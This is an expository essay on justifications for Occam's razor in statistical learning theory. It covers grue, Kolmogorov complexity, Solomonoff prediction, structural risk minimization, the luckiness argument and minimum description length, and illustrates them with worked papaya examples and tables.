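The green hypothesis seems simpler than the grue hypothesis when "green" and "blue" are the basic words, because the definition of "grue" then mentions a time and that of "green" does not. Goodman introduced a second word, *bleen*, for objects that are either examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. For people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words, "green" needs the long definition: an object is green if it is either examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so the length of a definition cannot determine which pair to start from.

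The same construction works for papayas. Call a papaya *brellow* if it is yellow and unbruised, or bruised and not yellow. A newcomer who records whether each papaya is brellow instead of whether it is yellow loses no information, because the yellow papayas are those that are brellow and unbruised, or bruised and not brellow. With 20 features there are again 3^20 conjunctions, and 250 examples are again enough for 10% error at 95% confidence if one of the conjunctions is the true rule. But each vocabulary has conjunctions that the other lacks, such as "yellow" in the old one and "brellow" in the new one. The guarantee is the same for both classes, but how likely each is to contain a good rule depends on how papayas ripen.

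The philosopher John Norton draws a similar conclusion about curve fitting. As Sterkenburg reports, Norton holds that descriptive complexity is a good guide to the truth only if the language makes true claims simple. Choosing such a language takes knowledge of the subject.

Goodman's original example also depends on the future differing from the past, a case that learning theory's bounds do not cover. The bounds assume that the sample and all later emeralds, each with its date of examination, come from the same distribution. If emeralds on which the two hypotheses disagree made up more than 0.3% of that distribution, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one with probability above 95%. So if the sample includes none, either the two hypotheses have nearly the same true risk or the sample was unlucky. Sterkenburg accordingly describes the assumption of a single distribution as a kind of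 uniformity of nature.

### Whether Kolmogorov complexity removes the choice

Kolmogorov complexity is the main proposal for measuring description length without relying on an arbitrary language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any other computer's programs. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) quotes the standard textbook, in which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi present low Kolmogorov complexity as an "objective and absolute definition" of simplicity.

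Their claim rests on the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U. The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that lets one machine run programs written for another. If an interpreter for V takes c bits on U, any program for V becomes a program for U once the interpreter stands in front of it, and its length grows by c bits. The same holds in the other direction, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter. It does not depend on x.

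But c does depend on the machines, and it can be of any size. Suppose that on machine U the plain rule has a complexity of 20 bits and the patchwork rule 200. Build a machine V that works as follows:

- If the input is 20 zeros, V prints the patchwork rule.
- If the input is 180 ones followed by a program for U, V runs that program.

V can run everything that U can, so it is also universal. On V the patchwork rule has a complexity of 20 bits. The plain rule needs the 180 ones followed by its old 20-bit program, a total of 200 bits. The invariance theorem holds with c = 180, but the two rules have still swapped error terms. With a preamble of 100,000 ones instead of 180, the plain rule would take 100,020 bits.

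The theorem and this example can both be correct because they make the choices in a different order. If U and V are fixed first, the difference of at most 180 bits becomes negligible as the objects get longer. With a million examples, the error terms for 20 and 200 bits are only about 0.003 and 0.008. But a learner comparing two hypotheses on one sample has already fixed the hypotheses and the sample, so the choice of machine can have any effect. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, writes that the difference in complexity for a given sequence "can be literally anything".

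No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so anyone who applies the idea also has to choose a computable substitute, such as the length of a compressed file.

### An Occam theorem with Kolmogorov complexity

*Sharpening Occam's Razor* replaces ordinary description length in the Occam theorem with Kolmogorov complexity. Li, Tromp and Vitányi consider this an improvement because a clumsy notation can make a hypothesis look longer than necessary and so inflate the required sample. They define the compression f(m) as the number of examples m divided by the complexity of the hypothesis that the method returns. A method that fits every sample then learns if

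m ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ) and f(m) ≥ (2 ln 2)/ε

For 10% error and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 74 examples and must compress them by a factor of about 14. The proof again counts hypotheses. About 2^(m/f(m)) have a complexity that low, and each bad one fits the sample with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

The theorem uses conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the returned hypothesis from the true rule. If the method returns the true rule, this complexity is close to zero, even if the rule takes a million bits to write down. The learner does not know the true rule, but the proof may use it because it is fixed before the sample is drawn. Conditional complexity therefore measures how many hypotheses the method could return when that rule is true, not how simple the returned hypothesis is.

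Li, Tromp and Vitányi's example of conjunctions shows the difference. Suppose there are 400 features and the true rule has 380 literals. The elimination method never deletes a literal of the true rule. For each of the other 20 features, it can end up with the feature, its negation or neither. It can therefore return only 3^20 conjunctions, apart from the contradictory list it returns when no papaya in the sample is tasty. For 10% error at 95% confidence, the counting formula gives about 250 examples for these conjunctions and about 4,420 for all conjunctions over the 400 features. Li, Tromp and Vitányi conclude that the elimination method often needs fewer examples than Haussler's greedy method, although the greedy method looks for a short rule. But they compare upper limits on the number of examples, which does not prove that the greedy method needs more.

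Their other application is DNA sequencing, where the hypothesis is a string of about three billion letters and each example is a fragment of about 500 letters. Laboratories commonly reconstruct the string by repeatedly merging the two fragments with the largest overlap. If the result is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one, as many researchers believe, the Kolmogorov version reduces the required number of fragments about sevenfold. The saving comes from describing the same string by pointers into the true sequence. The fragments fall into at most about 12 million overlapping groups, and for each group the description only has to locate the first and last fragment and record how they merge.

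Li, Tromp and Vitányi call their measure "absolute and objective" because universal machines can simulate one another. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes description lengths by at most a constant. At 10% error, an extra 180 bits in the ordinary description-length formula would raise the required sample by about 1,250 examples. The constant doesn't affect statements about how the sample size grows, which are the theorem's main use.

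### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff used description length to assign weights that serve as probabilities and enter directly into predictions. His theory is Bayesian. The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each possibility, and revises it as data arrive. In the weighted bound, by contrast, a weight is a share of the failure probability, and a hypothesis with a low weight may be as likely to be accurate as any other.

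The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence. Feed a universal machine U with the results of fair coin tosses, and let Q(σ) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence σ. Each program ρ of |ρ| bits comes up with probability 2^−|ρ|, so

Q(σ) = the sum of 2^−|ρ| over all programs ρ whose output begins with σ

where the sum leaves out programs that merely extend another program on the list. The predicted probability that bit b comes next is Q(σb)/Q(σ). A sequence with a short program gets a high probability, so the method favours continuations that keep the whole sequence compressible.

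The choice of language matters more here than in the weighted bound. Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen 1,000 bits and considers only two programs, one of 20 bits and one of 200. Both programs print those 1,000 bits but differ on the next. Because both fit the data perfectly, the odds between them are still the prior odds, about 1.5 × 10^54 to 1 in favour of the shorter. The learner is therefore practically certain that the next bit will be the one the shorter program prints, but would be practically certain of the opposite bit in a language that swaps the two lengths.

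Proponents can point to a bound on the learner's total loss. Let the loss on each prediction be log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the bit that occurred. On any sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any predictor with weight w in the mixture by at most log₂(1/w). If the 200-bit program is correct, the learner loses about 180 bits on the one bad prediction, but never more than 200 bits in total. Solomonoff also proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the correct probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

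Li and Vitányi take this convergence to show that compression is almost always the best strategy for prediction. In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument for Occam's razor from such remarks. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity makes a predictor reliable. Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics but argues that this preference is not what makes the predictors reliable.

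Sterkenburg's argument uses the representation theorem that the Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal machine, are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give a positive, computable weight to every effective source. A source is a process that generates bits with certain probabilities, and it is effective if a program can approximate those probabilities from below. A Bayesian mixture converges to the right predictions if the true source is among those it includes, so Solomonoff's predictors are reliable for every effective source. He concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity is really an assumption that the true source is effective, and that the argument shows the predictors to be reliable only when this assumption holds.

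In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the link with length is optional. Universal machines fed with flips of a biased coin yield the same family of predictors as those fed with flips of a fair one. If the coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9, a string of ten 1s has probability of about 0.35, and the single bit 0 has probability 0.1. The longer string then has the larger weight, but the predictors are just as reliable.

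### Convergence, computation and the gold standard

Critics of Solomonoff's method object that its predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Proponents answer that predictors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. Critics also object that no program can calculate the predictions, and proponents answer that real programs can approximate them, for example by limiting the number of computing steps.

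The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that the two answers are incompatible. As Sterkenburg explains, two computable approximations need not come to agree, even when a computable process generates the data. A proponent who relies on approximations therefore cannot appeal to convergence to show that the choice of machine is harmless, because that argument requires predictors that no one can run.

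A 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam shows why approximations lose the guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program generates it. Every computable predictor, including every computable approximation to Solomonoff's, therefore fails on some computable sequence.

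Solomonoff defended his theory in 1997 by saying it can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for methods of induction. The standard can be useful even if no one reaches it. Sterkenburg compares it with ideal norms of rationality, which people can approach without fully meeting. The approximations approach the original definition as the limits on computing steps rise, so more computing power brings a method closer to the ideal.

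This is the best answer to the objection about computation, since it does not require any actual program to be universal. Sterkenburg doubts that it gives much guidance. Any computable method already counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limit on computing steps. Without a preferred machine, the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Proponents would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but every computable predictor does this for some description language. They could also argue that one universal machine is more natural than the others. Sterkenburg replies that such an argument would have to go beyond Solomonoff's theory, whose guarantee is the same for all universal machines, and would look much like an argument for expecting particular patterns in the data.

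## Polynomials ordered by degree: penalties that come from the class

A weight function can also divide the failure probability among whole subclasses of hypotheses. The bound then depends on capacity again, and the penalty for a single hypothesis depends on the subclass that contains it. The usual example is the class of polynomial separators. Suppose the newcomer measures colour and softness on scales from 0 to 1. A polynomial separator classifies a papaya as tasty when a certain polynomial in these two numbers is positive.

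Straight boundaries, which come from polynomials of degree 1, have VC dimension 3. Polynomials of degree at most 2 have six coefficients: one each for colour, softness, their squares, their product and a constant. Here too the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients. To see why it is at least 6, pick six papayas that do not all lie on one conic section, such as an ellipse or a pair of lines. A quadratic can take any values at these six points, so the class shatters them. For any seven papayas x_1, …, x_7, there are numbers a_1, …, a_7, at least one of them positive, such that every quadratic p satisfies

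a_1·p(x_1) + … + a_7·p(x_7) = 0

One labeling gives 1 to the papayas with a positive a and 0 to the rest. A quadratic that produced these labels would make the sum positive, so no quadratic produces them. The same argument gives a VC dimension of (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 for polynomials of degree at most n, which is 10 for cubics and 66 for degree 10. The class of all polynomial separators therefore has infinite VC dimension, and by the fundamental theorem no method can learn it.

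The newcomer could choose a single degree beforehand. But if the tasty papayas form a round cluster in the middle of the range, even the best straight boundary mislabels many of them, while a circle, which is a quadratic boundary, can separate them perfectly. A low degree keeps the estimation error small but risks a large approximation error, and a high degree does the reverse. This is the bias-complexity trade-off. Learning theory bounds only the estimation error. The approximation error depends on the unknown distribution, and Sutherland (2024) remarks in *Nonuniform Learning* that there is usually no clear way to estimate it from data.

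### Structural risk minimization

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a method in 1974 that chooses the degree and the polynomial together. Let H_n be the separators of degree at most n, with VC dimension d_n and weight w_n. By the fundamental theorem, the gap between empirical error and true risk in one subclass is at most a constant c times √((d_n + ln(1/δ))/m), except with probability δ. If H_n gets only the share w_n·δ of the failure probability, its error term becomes

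ε_n = c · √( (d_n + ln(1/w_n) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

As with weights on single hypotheses, all these limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee, called generalized uniform convergence, covers every polynomial separator, but the limit is looser for subclasses with higher capacity or lower weight.

Structural risk minimization again picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical error and error term. The error term now acts as a penalty set by the subclass, and a hypothesis that lies in several subclasses gets the smallest of their penalties. The table uses invented empirical errors, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, 95% confidence and a sample of 1,000 papayas. It sets c to 1, which is lower than the constants in the known proofs, so the penalties are useful for comparison but are not valid upper bounds on true risk.

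| Degree at most | VC dimension | Lowest empirical error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.210 | 0.082 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.120 | 0.102 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.123 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.103 | 0.144 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.100 | 0.166 | 0.266 |

The quadratic has the lowest sum, although every higher degree fits the sample better. With 10,000 papayas and the same empirical errors, the penalties shrink by a factor of about three and the cubic has the lowest sum, 0.144.

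The search ends even though there are infinitely many degrees. In Sutherland's version, the method runs empirical risk minimization in each subclass in turn and stops when the penalties of all later subclasses exceed the lowest sum of empirical risk and penalty found so far. In the table's example, only degrees 6 and 7 remain to be checked, because from degree 8 onward the penalty alone exceeds the lowest sum, 0.222.

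### What the method guarantees

The first guarantee is that the hypothesis the method returns has a true risk of at most its empirical error plus its penalty, both of which the newcomer can calculate. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound.

The second compares the returned hypothesis h with any other polynomial separator g. As in the bound for single hypotheses, the true risk of h exceeds that of g by at most twice g's penalty:

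R(h) ≤ R(g) + 2 · (penalty of g)

If g is the best separator of all, this bound limits how much the newcomer loses by not knowing g. Statisticians call it an oracle bound because only an oracle could tell the newcomer which g is best and how large its penalty is.

Sutherland shows that, with weights proportional to 1/n², a learner who doesn't know the right degree n in advance has at most about √(ln n / m) more error than one who does, where m is the number of examples. For degree 10, this limit is 0.048 with 1,000 examples and 0.015 with 10,000.

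The method's main practical drawback is that loose worst-case bounds make it favor simple subclasses too strongly, so its performance depends on how tight the proven bounds are. Practitioners more often fit several classes and compare the results on separate validation data. The idea of a penalty is still used in regularization, which adds to the empirical error a term that discourages complex solutions. Sutherland groups linear rules by the length of their weight vector, doubling the permitted length from one subclass to the next. The resulting penalty grows roughly in proportion to the length, which is close to the standard regularized form of logistic regression.

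The Akaike criterion that Forster and Sober discussed also scores families of curves. A family's score is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under its best-fitting curve, minus the number of adjustable parameters. A cubic has two more coefficients than a straight line, so the cubics score higher only if their best curve makes the data more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the best line does. As in structural risk minimization, a curve's penalty comes from its family, but the Akaike penalty counts parameters instead of measuring capacity. Its usual derivation also assumes a large sample without specifying how large.

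### Regrouping the polynomials

One rule labels a papaya tasty if its softness exceeds the ninth power of its colour. No polynomial of lower degree has the same boundary, so the rule belongs to the subclass of degree 9, which has VC dimension 55. With 1,000 papayas and the table's settings, the rule's penalty is 0.253.

The newcomer could instead begin the list with all polynomials with only two terms, of any degree, such as softness minus the ninth power of colour. On logarithmic scales for colour and softness, the boundary of a two-term polynomial is a straight line, so this subclass has VC dimension 3. If this subclass gets weight 1/2 and every other subclass moves down one place, the penalty for the ninth-power rule falls from 0.253 to 0.082. The penalty for straight boundaries with three terms rises only from 0.082 to 0.086.

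As with a change of description language, both lists give valid guarantees if the newcomer fixes them before tasting. The penalty depends on the capacity and weight of the group in which someone placed the rule.

### Three guarantees of different strength

Structural risk minimization cannot make the class of all polynomials learnable in the sense of the fundamental theorem, but it achieves a weaker guarantee. The three standard guarantees differ in what the required sample size may depend on besides the desired accuracy and confidence.

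| Guarantee | The sample size may also depend on | Where it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | nothing else | classes of finite VC dimension |
| Nonuniform learnability | the hypothesis to be matched | countable unions of such classes |
| Consistency | that hypothesis and the distribution | even the class of all hypotheses |

The polynomials are nonuniformly learnable, but no single number of examples is enough for every degree. With c again set to 1, the oracle bound requires about 2,700 examples to come within 0.1 of the best straight boundary and about 30,400 to come as close to the best boundary of degree 10. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that nonuniform learnability is useful for planning, because a learner who does not know which hypothesis is best does not know how many examples to collect.

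Every nonuniformly learnable class is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, and Sutherland gives a short proof. Given a method that nonuniformly learns the class, a hypothesis belongs to group k if k examples are enough for the method to come within 0.1 of the hypothesis's true risk with 90% probability. Every hypothesis falls into some group. If a group had infinite VC dimension, the shattered-set argument behind the fundamental theorem would supply a distribution on which some hypothesis in the group makes no errors but the method, given k examples, misses this target more than 10% of the time. So each group has finite VC dimension. The proof makes no assumption about how the method works, so any method that nonuniformly learns the polynomials divides them into groups of limited capacity, even if it never calculates a penalty.

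A method is consistent if its true risk approaches the best possible value as the sample grows, however slowly. Structural risk minimization is consistent if its subclasses eventually approximate every hypothesis, but so are much cruder methods. Suppose the newcomer records colour and softness in whole-number grades, memorizes every papaya and calls all unfamiliar combinations bad. The sample eventually includes nearly all the combinations that commonly occur, so this method is consistent too. If the measurements are continuous, no combination recurs and the method never improves. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take the success of memorization on grades as a reason to doubt the value of consistency guarantees.

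### No free lunch

When there are infinitely many possible instances, no list of classes with finite VC dimension, even an infinite one, can cover every hypothesis, so structural risk minimization still needs assumptions about the world. This follows from a diagonal argument. Let H_1, H_2, … be any list of such classes, and choose disjoint finite sets of instances A_1, A_2, …, with each A_n larger than the VC dimension of H_n. Since H_n cannot shatter A_n, it misses at least one labelling of that set. A hypothesis that gives each A_n a labelling that H_n misses therefore belongs to no class on the list.

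The class of all hypotheses is therefore not nonuniformly learnable, and so not PAC learnable either. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. In their usual form, every learning method does badly on some distribution on which another method does well. In his 1999 critique, Domingos applied this to Occam's razor and concluded that for every domain in which a simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is.

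In his 2024 paper, Sterkenburg draws on joint work with Peter Grünwald to reconcile the no-free-lunch theorems with the positive guarantees. Empirical risk minimization takes two inputs, a sample and a hypothesis class. For every class of low capacity, the method is guaranteed to give a result close to the best in that class. The no-free-lunch theorems apply once the class is fixed, because it is then a poor fit for some distributions. Structural risk minimization works the same way, except that its second input is a weighted list of subclasses. The guarantees for both methods are model-relative.

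### Keeping the class simple

Sterkenburg's 2024 paper nevertheless derives a qualified version of Occam's razor. It begins with a learner who already knows something about the problem and wants a method that is reliable relative to that knowledge. By the fundamental theorem, such a method exists only if the learner expresses the knowledge as a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The learner should therefore choose the class with the lowest capacity that the knowledge allows.

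This is a means-ends argument, which identifies what a learner must do to achieve a given end without assuming that the truth is simple. It also doesn't treat a reason to prefer small classes as a reason to prefer short hypotheses, because its advice concerns only the class. Engineers have followed such advice. In a 1989 paper on recognizing handwritten digits, Yann LeCun and colleagues explained that they reduced the number of free parameters in their neural network partly to lower its VC dimension.

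Without the words "that the knowledge allows", the argument would always recommend a class with one member. These words also limit the argument, because a newcomer who has no idea what shape the boundary takes has no grounds for stopping at quadratics, and the argument provides no guarantee for the class of all polynomials. In the 2026 sequel, Sterkenburg concedes that much of modern machine learning starts from rich classes of this kind.

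### Trading fit for simplicity

The sequel extends the argument to such classes. A learner who cannot justify a single class of finite VC dimension may still accept a countable union of classes that each have finite VC dimension. To get the two guarantees of structural risk minimization, the learner must divide the union into subclasses and give up some fit when a subclass of lower capacity does nearly as well. Sterkenburg's second norm is therefore to trade fit for simplicity.

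The case for preferring early subclasses may be circular. The guarantees are better when a good hypothesis comes early in the list, so the preference may just amount to assuming that one does. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) makes this worry precise by comparing a simple family of low VC dimension with a complex family of higher dimension, where neither contains the other. A member of one family generates the data, with added noise. Let Δ be the difference between the lowest true risks in the two families, and let s and t be the error terms of the simple and the complex family. Empirical risk minimization picks from the correct family with the required probability if s + t < Δ. For structural risk minimization, the condition is weaker, 2s < Δ, if the simple family is correct, but stronger, 2t < Δ, if the complex one is.

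For dimensions 3 and 10, a difference of 0.2 and 95% confidence, their formulas give these sample sizes:

| Correct family | Empirical risk minimization | Structural risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | about 5,600 | about 3,100 |
| Complex | about 5,600 | about 9,000 |

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a preference for simplicity "provably slows down" learning in a complex world. They acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the table shows when each guarantee begins, not how fast each method learns. Their assumption that neither family contains the other also excludes polynomials ordered by degree.

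The result also depends on counting success as finding the correct family. If the aim is instead low true risk, the same error terms guarantee that both methods come within 2t of the lowest true risk in the complex world. In the simple world, structural risk minimization is guaranteed to come within 2s, and empirical risk minimization within s + t. Preferring the simple family therefore does not weaken the guarantee on true risk and may improve it. The objection still applies to a learner who wants to know which kind of process generated the data, because that learner may need more data to be assured of the answer.

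### Simplicity as a stand-in for facts

Norton argues more generally, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that whenever an appeal to simplicity is good evidence for a conclusion, it is shorthand for background facts. He gives the example of bird tracks on a beach, which we interpret using what we know about birds. When we see a single line of tracks, we assume that one two-legged bird made them, not two one-legged birds hopping in step, and we might say that one bird is the simpler explanation. But when many tracks criss-cross the sand, we assume a flock, although a single busy bird would be simpler.

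Norton applies the same analysis to curve fitting. Moving from lines to quadratics to cubics works well if the early families correspond to the strongest or most probable processes in the domain, and he thinks this correspondence justifies the order. A later chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction* treats the Akaike criterion as another case where simplicity stands in for background facts.

The two-term polynomials support Norton on the choice of list. Whether the newcomer should start with straight boundaries or with two-term polynomials depends on how colour and softness relate to taste, which learning theory does not determine. Sterkenburg agrees, and maintains only that the preference for early subclasses is more than a claim about the world. He quotes Grünwald's remark that a strategy "cannot be true or false", only clever or stupid, and argues that preferring simple subclasses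 can be clever even when the truth is complex.

Sterkenburg's first illustration is consistency. When measurements are continuous, empirical risk minimization over all polynomials is not consistent, because any sample of distinct papayas has a polynomial that fits it perfectly. Structural risk minimization is consistent whether or not the best boundary is simple. Sterkenburg infers that consistency requires regularization. But he also notes that nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new papaya by a vote among the most similar ones in the sample, are consistent, and they do not use a list of subclasses. The example therefore shows that regularization can work without assuming simplicity, but it does not show that regularization is necessary. Sterkenburg himself considers consistency too weak to support the argument.

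### The luckiness argument

His main argument adapts the idea of luckiness from Grünwald's work on minimum description length. A learner who divides a large class into ordered subclasses gains a lot if an early subclass contains a good hypothesis, and loses little if only a late one does.

Suppose the newcomer uses hardness alone and considers polynomials of degree up to 99. These form 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and each gets a weight of 1/100. At 95% confidence, the error term is proportional to √(100 + ln 20) for empirical risk minimization over the whole class, and to √(n + ln 100 + ln 20) for structural risk minimization on subclass n. The constant c and the sample size cancel when the two are compared.

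| Subclass with the best hypothesis | Error term relative to that for the whole class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

The bound for the 25th subclass is a little over half the bound for the whole class. Dividing the class lowers the bound for the first 95 subclasses and raises it for the last five, by at most about 2%. The increase is small because dividing a class into N subclasses adds only ln N to a sum that already contains the VC dimension.

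Sterkenburg also tries the argument on straight and quadratic boundaries in the plane and finds the advantage unimpressive. But he gives their VC dimensions as 4 and 5, when they are 3 and 6. With his figures, the division tightens the bound by 2% if the best boundary is straight and loosens it by 4% if not. The example supports his argument better with the correct dimensions, which raise the gain to 14% and leave the loss at 4%.

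Two limits remain. These are comparisons of upper bounds, and actual errors may compare differently. And if the bound for the whole class was too weak to be useful, it does not help an unlucky learner that the new one is only 2% worse. Sterkenburg answers the second point with the what-you-see-is-what-you-get bound, which shows the learner which situation is likely:

- If the method returns a hypothesis with low empirical error from an early subclass, its penalty is small, and the learner has some reason to trust it.
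- If the empirical error is high but the subclass is early, the small penalty indicates that the true risk is high too, so the learner should reconsider the list.
- If the hypothesis comes from a late subclass, the data have outweighed a large difference in penalties, which suggests that the list suits the problem badly.

The third inference is informal, as Sterkenburg says, because its probability depends on which distributions one considers. In all three inferences, it is also difficult to move from a guarantee about the procedure to a conclusion about one result.

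The luckiness argument justifies a preference without assuming that the truth is simple. But the preference is for early subclasses in a nested list, and the same calculation would support the early subclasses of a list ordered by a different principle, provided the capacities rose in the same way. Norton could accept this. He does not object to trying simple hypotheses first as an efficient way of searching. For example, Edwin Hubble's 1929 proposal that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance was easier to handle than a tenth-order polynomial, and new data would have exposed an error in it sooner. Norton calls such reasons merely pragmatic, whereas Sterkenburg calls his own reason methodological because it serves accurate prediction rather than convenience. They differ mostly over that label, since both hold that choosing a good list requires knowledge of the domain.

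### Prediction and truth

Another objection would hold however strong the guarantees were. Shalizi writes in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that Occam's razor "is about truth, not about generalization performance". The philosopher Kevin Kelly has developed this point at length, and Kelly (2008) observes that simpler models can predict better in noisy data even when the truth is known in advance to be complex.

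Suppose papayas from the north of the island are on average 0.1 points sweeter than those from the south, and that each measured difference between a northern and a southern papaya varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A newcomer who averages 20 such differences gets an estimate with an expected squared error of 1/20, or 0.05, while one who assumes there is no difference has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. The false assumption therefore gives the more accurate prediction, even if the newcomer knows it is false.

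Kelly raises two more objections. The first is that a rule that predicts well under one distribution may fail when people act on it. For example, a rule may predict that fragrant papayas are tasty, but farmers who start perfuming their fruit will change the connection between fragrance and taste. The second is that arguments about overfitting need random noise, whereas Occam's razor seems just as compelling without it. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, conclude that arguments from prediction do not explain how a preference for simplicity helps us find true theories, unless we already assume that the truth is simple.

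Kelly instead tries to show that a scientist who favours simpler theories reaches the truth by a more direct route. Fitzpatrick argues in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that this approach has the opposite weakness. A direct route to the truth gives no assurance that the scientist's current theory is close to it, so Kelly's argument does not justify using that theory for practical prediction.

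Sterkenburg accepts that his arguments cover only predictive accuracy on data from a stable distribution. Predictive accuracy is the right aim for the newcomer, who wants to know which papayas to eat. But a scientist who prefers the linear law of galaxies because they think it is more likely to be true needs a different argument, which neither the penalties nor the luckiness calculation provides.

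## Two psychophysical laws with two parameters each: description length used to measure a class

A penalty that counts parameters cannot separate two classes with equally many. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has a well-known pair of this kind. Both laws relate the intensity x of a stimulus, such as a light, to the strength y of the sensation:

- Stevens's power law: y = a·x^b + noise
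- Fechner's logarithmic law: y = a·ln(x + b) + noise

Each law has two adjustable parameters, a and b, so the Akaike criterion penalizes them equally. In 2000 Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four measurements from Fechner's law, with a and b fixed, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples, as Grünwald reports in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Which law describes perception is a separate question. The Simons Foundation's *Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United* (2024) describes a framework that reconciles Stevens's law with Weber's, on which Fechner based his own.

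Grünwald uses the example to explain minimum description length (MDL), a theory of inference that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Its principle is to choose the explanation that allows the shortest description of the data. The textbook bound with the same name adds a hypothesis's length to its error rate, whereas Rissanen's theory measures everything in bits. The first version of the theory roughly amounts to a preference for short hypotheses, as the name suggests, but the modern version does not.

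### The two-part code

In the first version, the learner describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with its help. The best hypothesis minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the first part in bits and L(D|H) the length of the second. The hypotheses are probabilistic, which means that each gives a probability to every possible data set. For the second part there is a standard code, which needs about −log₂ P(D|H) bits. Data that H makes probable therefore get a short description.

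The first part has no standard code. Suppose there are nine coins, which land heads with probability 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and 1,000 tosses of one of them give 750 heads. Code A uses one bit to name the 0.7 coin and four bits to name any other. Code B uses one bit for the 0.8 coin and four bits for any other. Both are valid prefix-free codes.

| Coin | Bits for the data | Total with code A | Total with code B |
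|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 820.2 | 821.2 | 824.2 |
| 0.8 | 821.9 | 825.9 | 822.9 |

Code A selects the 0.7 coin and code B the 0.8 coin. With 10,000 tosses and the same share of heads, the 0.7 coin would describe the data in about 18 fewer bits than the 0.8 coin, and both codes would select it. But for a given sample and any hypothesis, some code gives that hypothesis a long description, and Grünwald concludes that the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Rissanen's first answer was to look for the code with the shortest total length in the worst case. This required rounding continuous parameters to a grid, which is cumbersome and not always feasible.

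### One code for a whole class

Refined MDL, which Rissanen completed in 1996, assigns a code to the class and never describes a single hypothesis. Ideally, this code would describe every data set as briefly as the hypothesis that fits it best does. No such code exists, and two tosses are enough to show this for a class that contains a coin for every probability of heads between 0 and 1.

| Tosses | Best-fitting probability of heads | Probability it gives the tosses | Divided by 2.5 |
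|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| heads, tails | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| tails, heads | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| tails, tails | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The numbers in the third column add up to 2.5, so they are not a probability distribution, and by Kraft's inequality no code has the corresponding lengths. Dividing them by 2.5 gives the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. For every sequence of tosses, the NML code uses log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32, more bits than the code based on the coin that best fits that sequence.

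For any class M of probabilistic hypotheses, this excess is the parametric complexity:

COMP(M) = log₂ of the sum, over all possible data sets D, of the highest P(D|H) that any H in M gives

The length of the data under the NML code is −log₂ of the best fit plus COMP(M), and refined MDL selects the class with the smallest total. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. Because probabilities add up to one, any other distribution must give some data set a lower probability than the NML distribution does, and its excess on that data set is larger than COMP(M).

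The code length of a sequence equals the total logarithmic loss (the measure used above for Solomonoff's method) from predicting its outcomes one at a time. COMP(M) is therefore also the smallest excess loss, relative to the best hypothesis in M, that a predictor can guarantee on every sequence.

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, explain the protection against overfitting by the fact that the NML probabilities must add up to one, so a class that fits some data sets well has to fit others worse. They concede that this alone does not show that the method works well in practice, and they rely on the predictive interpretation and separate convergence theorems to show that it does.

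For 1,000 tosses there are 2^1000 sequences, but the best fit depends only on the number of heads, so the sum reduces to 1,001 terms. For n tosses it is close to √(nπ/2), which gives

COMP ≈ ½ log₂(nπ/2)

or about 5.3 bits for 1,000 tosses. (Grünwald's tutorial prints a value three bits lower because of a stray "−3" in the formula.)

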